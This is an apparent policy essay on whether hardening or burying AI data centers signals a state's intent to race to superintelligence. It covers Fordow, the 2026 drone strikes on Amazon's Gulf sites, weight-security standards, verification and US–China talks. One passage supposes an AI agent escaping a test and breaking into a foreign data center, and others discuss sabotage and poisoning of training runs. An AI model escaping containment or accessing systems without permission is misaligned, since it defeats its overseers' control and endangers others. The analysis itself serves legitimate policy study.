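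Stronger evidence about the plant's origins emerged in 2018, when Israel revealed that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded from these that Iran had first planned Fordow to make weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran called the documents fakes. If they are genuine, the 2009 estimate of the plant's capacity was very accurate, and Iran's story about a contingency center left out how the project began. The documents don't show what Iran intended by 2007, after it had apparently stopped its organised weapons work.

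Burial was probably the weakest part of the Western case. By 2007 even an Iran with a peaceful programme would have had good reason to put a plant inside a mountain, partly because the governments making that case had threatened it. The secrecy was stronger evidence, because rock protects centrifuges whether or not inspectors know about them. Fear of bombing therefore explains the tunnel better than it explains Iran's failure to report it, though a threatened state might also hide a plant to keep it off target lists. The small number of centrifuges suits a bomb programme, but it might also suit a modest backup.

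The Western governments seem to have been right that Iran wanted the option of a bomb, but it probably hadn't decided to build one. Barak himself accepted a few years later that Khamenei had given no such order. The example of the 1,000 imaginary states is too simple because each of them knows whether it wants a breakout, whereas a real government may bury a project so that it can put off the decision. Its rival would then have to estimate what the government will want once the project is safe, since there is no intention yet to discover.

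### What a buried training site would show

A buried site for training AI would be slow and expensive to build, so it would be good evidence that the owner thought the stakes were high. But a government might build one because it fears that a rival will bomb its data centers, because it fears that spies will steal its models, or because it wants to attempt a breakout without interference.

Fear of theft is the least convincing of these reasons for building underground. Thieves can copy model weights over a network or with an employee's help, and computer security protects against this better than burial does. A military site inside a mountain would make it easier to control who goes in and out, but so would a guarded building above ground. The rival would mostly have to judge whether the builder fears an attack or intends to break out.

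That is hard to do when the rival has been making threats. China's government can read American proposals to bomb its data centers, and American companies have seen Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf. A peaceful government in either country could reasonably want a bunker. This situation is closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

Hendrycks and Khoja are much more confident. They think that if a state hardened its project while rejecting talks and demands for transparency, even after its rivals had begun limited sabotage, this would be "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions and would justify further steps. Refusing to talk is worrying, but the sabotage gives even a peaceful state a strong reason to harden, and such a state might refuse inspections because they would show the saboteurs where to strike next. Hardening would be stronger evidence of belligerence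 if it came before the sabotage.

Digging is slow, which also weakens the inference. A government in a hurry to break out may put all its money into chips and computer security instead of a bunker. The last row of the table assumes that only 20% of breakout states bury their facilities, while half of the threatened peaceful states do. Burial is then weak evidence of innocence, and the rival should worry slightly more about a state still above ground. If superintelligence is further away, breakout states have time to dig, and a bunker looks more suspicious again.

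### Can a state show restraint by staying exposed?

If burying a project can suggest ambition, a state might try to reassure its rivals by leaving the project where they can destroy it. In principle this meets Spence's condition, because exposure is more dangerous for an ambitious state. Such a state has to expect an attack just as its breakout is about to succeed, while a peaceful state risks only theft and mistaken or opportunistic attacks.

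Exposure also avoids a problem with promises, which is that a rival may not believe them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it gained an AI advantage large enough to dominate them. The United States could tie its hands, in Fearon's sense, by setting up penalties it would suffer for aggression. To convince anyone, those penalties would have to exceed what even a very aggressive American government expected to gain. According to the paper, such commitments probably would not be credible on their own, because a country that powerful might no longer care about its reputation or other states' sanctions. If a data center is exposed, the rival can impose the penalty itself and need not trust the owner, as long as it acts before the breakout succeeds.

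Leaving a facility above ground would currently reveal little about a state's intentions. Almost every large data center is above ground, since burial takes years and most owners have never considered it. Ambitious and peaceful states are behaving the same way, so exposure doesn't help rivals tell them apart. It would mean more if a state could easily bury its project and publicly chose not to, or if it stopped work on a tunnel it had already started.

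Even if a state left its best-known data centers exposed, a rival would have to wonder whether the decisive work was happening at sites it couldn't see. Iran's plant at Natanz was open to inspectors, and American officials took this as a reason to look for a secret one.

Judging by the table, the gain would be modest in any case. Staying exposed lowers the rival's estimate from 10% to 5% if peaceful states feel safe, and only to 8% if they feel threatened. An exposed state is safer mainly because its rival can safely wait, and much less because the rival is less suspicious of it.

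Leaving a data center exposed to reassure a rival could create serious risks. If a great power can bomb a building, a smaller state may also be able to hit it with drones, and weak computer security lets in thieves as well as the rival. The rival could also threaten the data center to force concessions in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how states could expose AI development to sabotage only "by the right actors", and whether some version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be acceptable, but leaves both questions open. A partial answer might be to combine strong computer security and drone defences with buildings that heavy missiles could still destroy.

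A state could also leave its facilities above ground and rely on threats of punishment to deter attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another country steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. This would make exposed facilities safer, but it could also make their exposure less reassuring to a rival. A punishment severe enough to deter every attack would also deter an attack meant to stop a breakout, so the rival would gain nothing from being able to hit the building. An exception for attacks meant to stop a breakout would preserve the reassurance, but few governments would announce one. *AI Security Priorities* also recommends keeping the public version of the policy less specific than the classified one, so a rival might not know which attacks the United States would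 punish.

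## Could ordinary data-center protection be mistaken for strategic hardening?

The hypothetical states in the burial example had two reasons to protect an AI project: fear of attack and the wish to break out. Companies have a simpler reason, since their customers pay for uninterrupted service. Until 2026 this rarely led them to build anything a military analyst would notice. After Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf that year, bunkers and air defences began to look like sensible business precautions.

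### What companies already do

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into 39 regions, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Each region has at least three "availability zones", some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another, so customers can run copies of their systems in more than one place. Amazon says the sites also have duplicate power, water and data connections "so we can maintain continuous operations in an emergency". Guards, fences, cameras and alarms keep out intruders.

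Suppose a region has three zones that can each handle 100 units of work, and its customers need 180. If a fire closes one zone, the other two can handle 200 and customers may notice nothing. If two zones close, the last one can do little more than half the work. This design works well against accidents, which seldom close two zones at once, but an attacker can target two.

A few operators go further and build in disused mines, caves or Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* reports that companies had begun protecting their sites against politically motivated attacks even before the war, and that some had recently started building in nuclear-hardened bunkers. The owner of a Kansas bunker-property firm said this costs twice as much per square foot as building above ground. But John Bekisz of the consultancy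 Guidepost Solutions (2026) said that few companies were "actually taking the leap to build underground". Many were adding protection above ground instead, depending on the risks at each site.

### The attacks of March 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Amazon reported that "objects" had started a fire at its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that the authorities had cut the power to a cluster of them. A day later it confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* calls the UAE strike the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center.

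The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. A dozen core cloud services were disrupted. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE were seriously impaired, while the third kept working, though extra traffic strained it. One zone in Bahrain was also affected. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, although the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption and did not name Amazon.

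At first the damage looked possible to contain. The drones disrupted services in only two countries, whereas a software failure at Amazon the previous October had affected much of the internet for about 15 hours. By mid-March only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected, and major customers had moved their work elsewhere, according to research by DC Byte cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

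Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed another attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers who had kept their data only there lost access to it. Amazon said the damage at several Bahrain sites went beyond what its services could withstand.

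Amazon was still repairing the other two UAE zones, so even the one that kept working in March must have had problems later. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* adds that Amazon expects to update its Bahrain customers in early 2027.

Iran treated these sites as partly military. The Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the American military. On 31 March they warned that 18 American companies in the region, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan, were now "legitimate targets". Simanjuntak explains that Iran suspected the companies of supporting American intelligence operations.

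### What insurers, companies and governments did next

Most commercial property insurance excludes damage from war. Lawyers at Bracewell (2026) think owners in Gulf states that were not parties to the war may still have a credible argument for payment. But Amazon's insurance did not cover the about $150 million in credits it gave customers, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*.

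Owners can buy separate war insurance, but its price rose twentyfold in about a month. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reports that $100 million of cover cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by early April. Developers could previously buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single site, but by then the most they could get was about $100 million.

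That is very little for a large AI site. Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build, will cost $30 billion, and $100 million is about a third of 1% of that. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site in the Middle East that "can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". An owner who can't insure a building has more reason to protect it or build somewhere else.

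Some money went outside the Gulf. One fund manager told Semafor that investors had become more interested in European data centers, and analysts expected customers to store their data in more places. But *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran failed to end the Gulf's AI ambitions, and the UAE seems to have decided to protect its largest project instead of abandoning it.

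Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles. In September six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan because of the war. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that most of the computing beyond the first phase would likely go to other sites around the country, some of it underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign would also include interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The developer, G42, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to final.

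These changes would make sense even without a race between the United States and China. Iran, a nearby enemy, has already hit data centers in the UAE, and in April it released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure investors.

A Chinese analyst might still be alarmed. The campus depends on American chips, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them. At full size, the campus would have roughly four times the present capacity of Colossus 2. To Beijing, the United States might appear to be helping an ally put a very large AI project out of China's reach.

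Brookings warns that concrete, burial, jamming and air defence are all costly, and may not reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones or prevent damage to the power supply. An owner who discovers this could keep adding defences and look increasingly like a state preparing for a breakout, without becoming much safer.

### Protecting the weights

The risk of theft gives companies another reason to build sites that look military. RAND distinguishes five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and one at level 5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the world's best state hackers. In 2025 no company had reached level 3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights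 as of December 2025, though a careful theft could go undetected.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for level 5 so far. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft borrows heavily from the rules for buildings where the US government keeps intelligence secrets. The computers would have no connection to outside networks and would sit in shielded rooms, windowless where safety codes allow, so that nobody outside could pick up their electrical signals. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present whenever anyone was working there.

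The weights get their own inner enclosure, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. This limit is a good defence because the files are so large. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to copy, which gives guards plenty of time to notice.

This does little to protect the building from a bomb, and may even make bombing more effective. Each inner enclosure must be in a single building, and large transfers between enclosures must be made on encrypted disks or other physical media. The authors acknowledge that this could make it impossible to spread a training run across several places. A company worried about missiles would want to spread its work out, so a concentrated, shielded site suggests that its owner is more worried about spies. But a distant observer who sees concrete walls and armed guards might conclude that the owner is more worried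 about missiles.

The timing could also worry a rival. The draft is meant mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research, because its models would then be most worth stealing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to fear a breakout at this same stage. Since the buildings take years to plan, the draft calls for companies to start now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to level 5 within six months. A rival would see a company preparing to shut out foreign intelligence agencies at short notice, just as its work became most dangerous.

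RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends special sites for running finished models in national security and emergency work. The sites would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The authors think such sites could be built with existing technology, although fixed software and restricted access would make them unsuitable for most customers. A rival has less to fear from a site that can only run finished models than from one that trains new ones, but it may be unable to tell them apart from outside.

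The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that Western AI data centers are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, who wrote it, explain that companies tend to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a theft. They want governments to develop a security standard for AI data centers, pay for research and move the supply of key components out of China. These are sensible measures against theft, but they would bring governments further into the design of commercial sites.

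### Secure against thieves but open to rivals

Stronger security creates a problem for MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that deterrence based on sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep terrorists and other non-state thieves from stealing their models. But security must also be weak enough for rival states to follow each other's progress and interfere with it.

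This means roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. A criminal gang could steal the weights of a project at level 1, while a project at level 5 might shut out every foreign intelligence agency, so its rivals could not see what it was doing or corrupt it.

It would be hard to keep a project secure against criminals without also shutting out a foreign agency. AI is making hackers more capable, so the security that stops a criminal gang today may not stop one next year. The owner would have to keep improving its defences, and any improvement might be enough to keep the agency out. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a state can keep sabotaging a rival that fixes each weakness after an attack.

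If China can get into an American project to corrupt a training run, it can probably copy the weights too, and perhaps Russia or North Korea can as well. An owner who leaves the project open to such sabotage would accept a high risk of theft by states in exchange for a somewhat lower risk of being bombed. Few companies would choose this, and their customers and government would probably object.

Even very strong security might leave some room for sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and check it for material planted to corrupt a model, but they admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. A rival might therefore still be able to poison a project's training data even if it could not steal the weights, but it would find it much harder to see how far the project had progressed or whether the poisoning had worked.

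Barnett and Scher suggest studying an early international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines, and perhaps tracking where AI chips are. A ban on bunkers would still let companies improve their computer security, which is what they need against thieves. But it would forbid some of what the UAE is planning, unless it made an exception for countries that face drone attacks.

### How a misreading could happen

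An American company building a new AI campus might add jammers and put some of the halls underground because its lenders, after the attacks in the Gulf, want protection from drones. It might also build a shielded, windowless section for its model weights and win a contract to run AI systems for the Pentagon. Each decision has an ordinary explanation, but Chinese intelligence would see the result without knowing the reasons for it.

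| What an analyst sees | An ordinary reason | A suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extra generators and cooling | Customers won't accept outages | The project is meant to survive an attack |
| The same work at several sites | One site might fail | Nobody can stop it with one strike |
| Windowless, shielded rooms with no outside connection | Spies want the weights | The owner is hiding a breakout |
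| Jammers and interceptors | Insurers and lenders fear drones | The armed forces are running the project |
| Underground halls | Drones again, or customers with sensitive data | The owner is escaping the threat of sabotage |

The company could explain its security measures, but telling the public where the weights are and how it guards them would help thieves. The site of Stargate UAE was not publicly known until Iran released a map of it with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Companies can also keep quiet about their security failures. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. If a company doesn't report such a breach to its own government, it is unlikely to tell a rival government enough to reassure it.

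The Pentagon contract makes the suspicious reading easier to believe. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that federal agencies and the armed forces are adopting AI so quickly that keeping data centers running has become a national security priority. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure and work more closely with companies to protect it. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines security gaps at such sites. All this is compatible with ordinary commercial computing, since governments also protect power stations and banks. But a foreign analyst would be right to conclude that the American government cares a great deal about these data centers.

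Intelligence analysts also have reason to assume the worst, because missing a real breakout could be disastrous, while a false alarm may never become public. Gladstone AI made a similar assumption when it predicted longer waits for Chinese components and, in a report quoted by Perrigo, called such delays "a sign that China is quietly diverting components to its own facilities". China might do that, but a worldwide rush to build data centers would also slow deliveries, and a reader who accepted the prediction could mistake an ordinary shortage for proof of a Chinese plan.

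A rival could attack because it misjudges how common the ordinary reasons for burying a project are. In the example of the 1,000 states, a buried project had a 40% chance of being meant for a breakout when 10% of the peaceful states buried theirs. If the threat of drones and pressure from insurers lead 30% of them to do so, the chance falls to about 18%, too low to justify an attack. A rival that had not noticed the change would still put the chance at 40% and would attack.

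A rival could also mistake strategic hardening for ordinary protection. If underground halls became normal for companies, a state that wanted a breakout could build its own and call it commercial, so a rival can't always accept the ordinary explanation.

No government is publicly known to have mistaken the ordinary protection of an AI facility for preparation for a breakout. Iran's attack on Amazon in Bahrain is not an example, because Iran objected to the work it believed the site was doing for the American military, not to the site's protection.

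An Iranian newspaper's account of the UAE's new plan shows how easily such a story can be exaggerated. Reuters reported that officials were considering mountain sites for military data, and mentioned separately that other countries had data centers in disused mines. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presented this as a settled plan to bury military and government computing in mines and mountain vaults. The article is closer to propaganda than to intelligence analysis, and it doesn't accuse the UAE of seeking superintelligence.

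The lack of a known case of such a mistake is only slightly reassuring. Very few AI sites have serious physical protection yet, so governments have had little to misread, and they rarely publish their intelligence assessments.

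## How could a rival tell defensive protection from preparation for a breakout?

A state that arms because it is afraid can frighten its neighbours into arming too, even if nobody wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. A neighbour has little reason to fear forts along a border, because forts can't invade, but tanks can defend a border or cross it, so the neighbour has to guess what they are for.

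A bunker for AI chips, like a tank, can serve defensive or aggressive aims. It would protect a harmless project from bombing, but it would also keep a rival from stopping a breakout. A finished bunker makes the site easier to defend, which is one of Jervis's conditions, but a rival couldn't tell from the bunker alone whether its owner wants to be left alone or wants a breakout.

Outsiders know roughly what a missile silo holds and can do, but the owner of a data center can change what its computers are doing in an afternoon without altering the building.

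### What a rival can observe

Some features of a site are more informative than others, though none of them settles what the owner intends.

| Feature | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Which weapons the owner wants to withstand | Why the owner expects an attack |
| Air defences | Whether the owner fears small drones or long-range missiles | What the computers are doing |
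| Independent power | How long the site could run without the grid | Whether the owner expects an attack or was tired of waiting for a grid connection |
| Number of chips | The most computing the site could do | How much of it goes to research |
| Secrecy | Whether the owner is hiding the site from inspectors or only from the public | Whether the owner is afraid of bombs or is planning a breakout |
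| Timing | Whether digging began before or after somebody threatened the site | What the owner will do once the site is safe |
| Military control | That the government cares about the site | Whether the armed forces only guard the project or also direct it |
| Outside customers | That some of the chips are doing ordinary work | What the other chips are doing |

How deep a data center is buried is probably the best guide to whom its owner fears. A few metres of concrete will stop a small drone. Eighty metres of granite makes sense only against a great power's heaviest bombs, so if the UAE buried a data center that deep, Iranian drones would not fully explain it. Even that depth would not prove preparation for a breakout, because the owner might only be protecting itself after a great power's analysts talked about bombing data centers.

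A rival could learn more from a change in how a company treats its customers than from anything about the building. If a government pooled the country's AI computing for research, as the July 2026 strike model assumes, customers would lose their service and complain in public, so a rival could find out without a spy. But a chip shortage would also lead companies to ration their services, and a company that already had enough chips for research could attempt a breakout without cutting off any customers.

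Several suspicious features together are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance of a breakout at 10%, and thinks that deep tunnels, air defences, a private power station and military guards each double the odds. Counting all four separately raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, or a 64% chance. But an owner who expects an attack will probably order all four at once. If they all follow from one decision, the rival should double the odds only once, which gives 18%. In the earlier model of the closing window, an attack became worthwhile at 25%, so counting the features separately could lead the rival to start a war.

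### Is a superintelligence project easy to recognise?

Whether outsiders could recognise a breakout depends partly on how different it would look from ordinary AI business. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies with both military and civilian uses are easier for states to control by agreement than others. The explanation rests on how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated.

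Biotechnology has both problems. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. The article puts frontier AI computing between the easy and hard cases.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the theory to superintelligence and are optimistic. They accept that states could not control AI in general, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out, because it would need the largest data centers, filled with chips that inspectors could identify. It would also have little connection with the rest of the economy, because nobody can depend on superintelligence before it exists. They suggest that states keep the computers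 that train such systems separate from those their armed forces use, so that inspectors would not see military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic about AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place it in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical and so mixed together that effective monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets.

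Vaynman and Volpe want to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, while Katzke and Futerman want to distinguish one enormous project from everything else. A rival worried about a breakout cares more about the enormous project, which might do no military work until it had succeeded. So Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI in general does not refute Katzke and Futerman.

A bigger problem is that the largest data centers already exist and belong to companies that can use the same chips for research and for customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips at a site and normally uses 40,000 of them for customers and the rest for research. If it moved 30,000 of the customer chips to research one night, research would go from 60,000 chips to 90,000, while the site's power use and heat might barely change.

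A breakout could look like ordinary business. Having AI systems take over AI research would mean running a great many copies of a finished model, as serving customers already does. An outside observer would have no obvious way to tell whether the copies were answering customers' requests or designing their own successor.

Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival would notice a very large training site, but the rival could not infer from the site alone that its owner was attempting a breakout. Their argument works best for a treaty that bans all such sites, since finding one would then prove a violation. That treaty would be very expensive because it would also close data centers that millions of paying customers rely on. They concede that control would become harder if training no longer needed very large sites.

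Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies create the missing distinction by forming an "AI cartel". It would enforce common standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, that made military systems recognisable. They think companies would join to win government business and keep access to valuable markets. This might help with AI in weapons, but it would do less about a breakout, which a company could attempt entirely on chips with civilian markings. A more relevant standard would keep research chips in separate halls and stop companies from switching customers' chips to research. Companies would probably resist it because they value being able to move chips around.

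### What inspectors would learn

An owner could let the rival send inspectors. Agreements like this are rare, even though arms races are expensive. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman calculated that the $2.7 trillion the world spent on its armed forces in 2016 could have ended world poverty and increased research spending by half, among other things. In a 2020 paper that Katzke and Futerman quote, they argue that treaties are rare because a state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, "but not so much as to threaten its security".

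This trade-off is especially severe for a buried data center. Its openings are its weak points, as they were at Fordow, and an inspector would see the ventilation shafts, cooling pipes, cable routes and store of spare parts. Information about the building would stay accurate for decades, while findings about the computing could be out of date within a week. If relations later broke down, the rival would still know the building's layout after the inspections had ceased to reassure it.

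The owner of an exposed site gives up less by allowing inspections, because satellites already show a rival where to aim. Inspectors might still learn how to break into the computers or copy the models. Katzke and Futerman see a similar dilemma for the United States. If China can spy on an American superintelligence project, it may be able to keep pace by stealing the work, and if it can't, it may attack.

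Governments could reduce these costs in several ways, which suit different questions.

**Declared sites.** Each state would list its large AI data centers, with their power supply and purpose. Since rivals can already see most large sites, a list would reveal little. Its main benefit is that an undeclared site would itself be a violation, whatever its purpose. For example, the IAEA could find that Iran should have reported the Fordow plant even though governments still disagreed about what it was for. A list would be less helpful with small sites. Publishing exact locations could also help someone plan a drone attack, so governments might prefer to exchange their lists privately.

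Inspectors could visit a site during construction, before the chips arrive, when there are no models to steal and the thickness of the roof is still easy to measure. They would learn whether the site was being fortified, but not how the owner would use the computers.

Inspectors could use an instrument that examines something sensitive and reports only whether it passed. Arms-control specialists have designed such instruments for nuclear warheads, and a version for AI might check a chip's records to confirm that the chip had not been used in a forbidden training run. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, but the owner would suspect that it was a listening device, and the inspectors would suspect that the owner had tampered with it. Even if the instrument worked perfectly, someone would have to define a forbidden run, which is difficult if the breakout consists of running a model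 that is already trained.

Katzke and Futerman propose combining satellites with outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. That seems sensible, but most of these methods are much better at finding a large building than at determining what happens inside it.

### What would count as a forbidden fortification?

An agreement not to fortify AI projects has a great practical advantage because inspectors would only have to check for physical fortifications, not determine a rival's intentions, which they can hardly judge. But the agreement would need to define what counts as a bunker.

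Two states could define forbidden protection by a physical limit. For example, they could agree that no site using more than 100 megawatts may keep AI chips under more than 5 metres of rock, soil or concrete, and that nobody may start excavating a space for them. Owners could still install fences, jammers, drone interceptors and a thick roof. This limit would be easier to apply than the most direct definition, which would forbid any protection that could stop the rival's weapons. Under that definition, the rival would have to reveal how well its bombs worked, and the rule would change every time it built a better one.

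Even this simple rule has several weaknesses:

- Satellites can see digging but can't easily measure depth, as at Pickaxe Mountain. A complete ban on underground chips would be easier to check than a 5-metre limit, but it would rule out some of the protection the UAE is considering against Iran.
- A state could use an old mine, or dig a tunnel for some other purpose and move the chips in later. A gigawatt of waste heat would give away a very large site. A site of 20 or 30 megawatts would be far harder to find.
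- The size limit would need regular revision. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given model every year, a limit of 100 megawatts would have to fall to about 12 within three years to cover the same work.
- Equal limits would not leave both countries equally exposed. Five metres of cover would do little against the heaviest American penetrating bomb. The same roof might be enough to protect an American site, given how far China's weapons would have to travel.
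- Computer security and spare capacity also protect a project, and the rule would limit neither. A company could obey it perfectly with sixty ordinary buildings and excellent defences against hackers.

The unequal exposure may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Negotiators could set different limits for each country, but then each country would have to reveal what it thought the other could destroy.

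The worse it would be to comply while the other side cheats, the more reliable the checks must be. Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They compare the choice between racing and holding back to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their table seems to print the last two numbers the wrong way round). With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too.

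That figure is low because the example makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race. Elsewhere the paper assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that being at a rival's mercy is the worst outcome for a state. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, a state has to be about 93% sure that the other side won't race. Katzke and Futerman would reply that racing is also terrible, since it could lead to war or to AI that nobody controls. If a race is worth −50 to each side, the threshold falls only to 86%.

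Satellites might provide that much confidence about a gigawatt bunker, so a ban on very large bunkers looks verifiable. A promise not to attempt a breakout inside an ordinary data center does not, because satellites could not provide the same confidence about how a company used its chips last week.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about how to tell defensive protection from preparation for a breakout. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for discussing incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. InfoCom, a Greek technology site,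 reported that the channel had no start date and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He thought a likely reason for notification would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anybody's permission.

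If an American AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese data center, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for sabotage. A quick explanation through a channel set up for such incidents might stop them from retaliating, but only if they believed it, and they would have reason to doubt it because a saboteur would give the same explanation.

According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods could help each side discuss how capable its models were. But they would reveal least about the models that matter most for a breakout, because a company might use those models for its own research and never release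 them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

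Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

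The two governments have made nothing public about where they build data centers or how they protect them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be about the most the relationship could allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

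Earlier talks went badly for a related reason. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They could easily see an American proposal that China leave its data centers within reach of American bombers as one.

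## If sabotage stops working, does deterrence come to rest on threats of major war?

Suppose a state rejects every limit on fortification and hardens its AI project until its rival can no longer corrupt the training runs or bomb the chips. The rival could accept the project and try to catch up. It could bargain, perhaps by offering to slow its own work if the state does the same. Or it could threaten something else the state values, such as its trade, navy or power grid.

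Relying on threats of major war would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* already allows for this, since the top of its escalation ladder includes hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. But sabotage that wrecks a training run stops it whether or not the owner gives in, while a port blockade stops the run only if the owner does.

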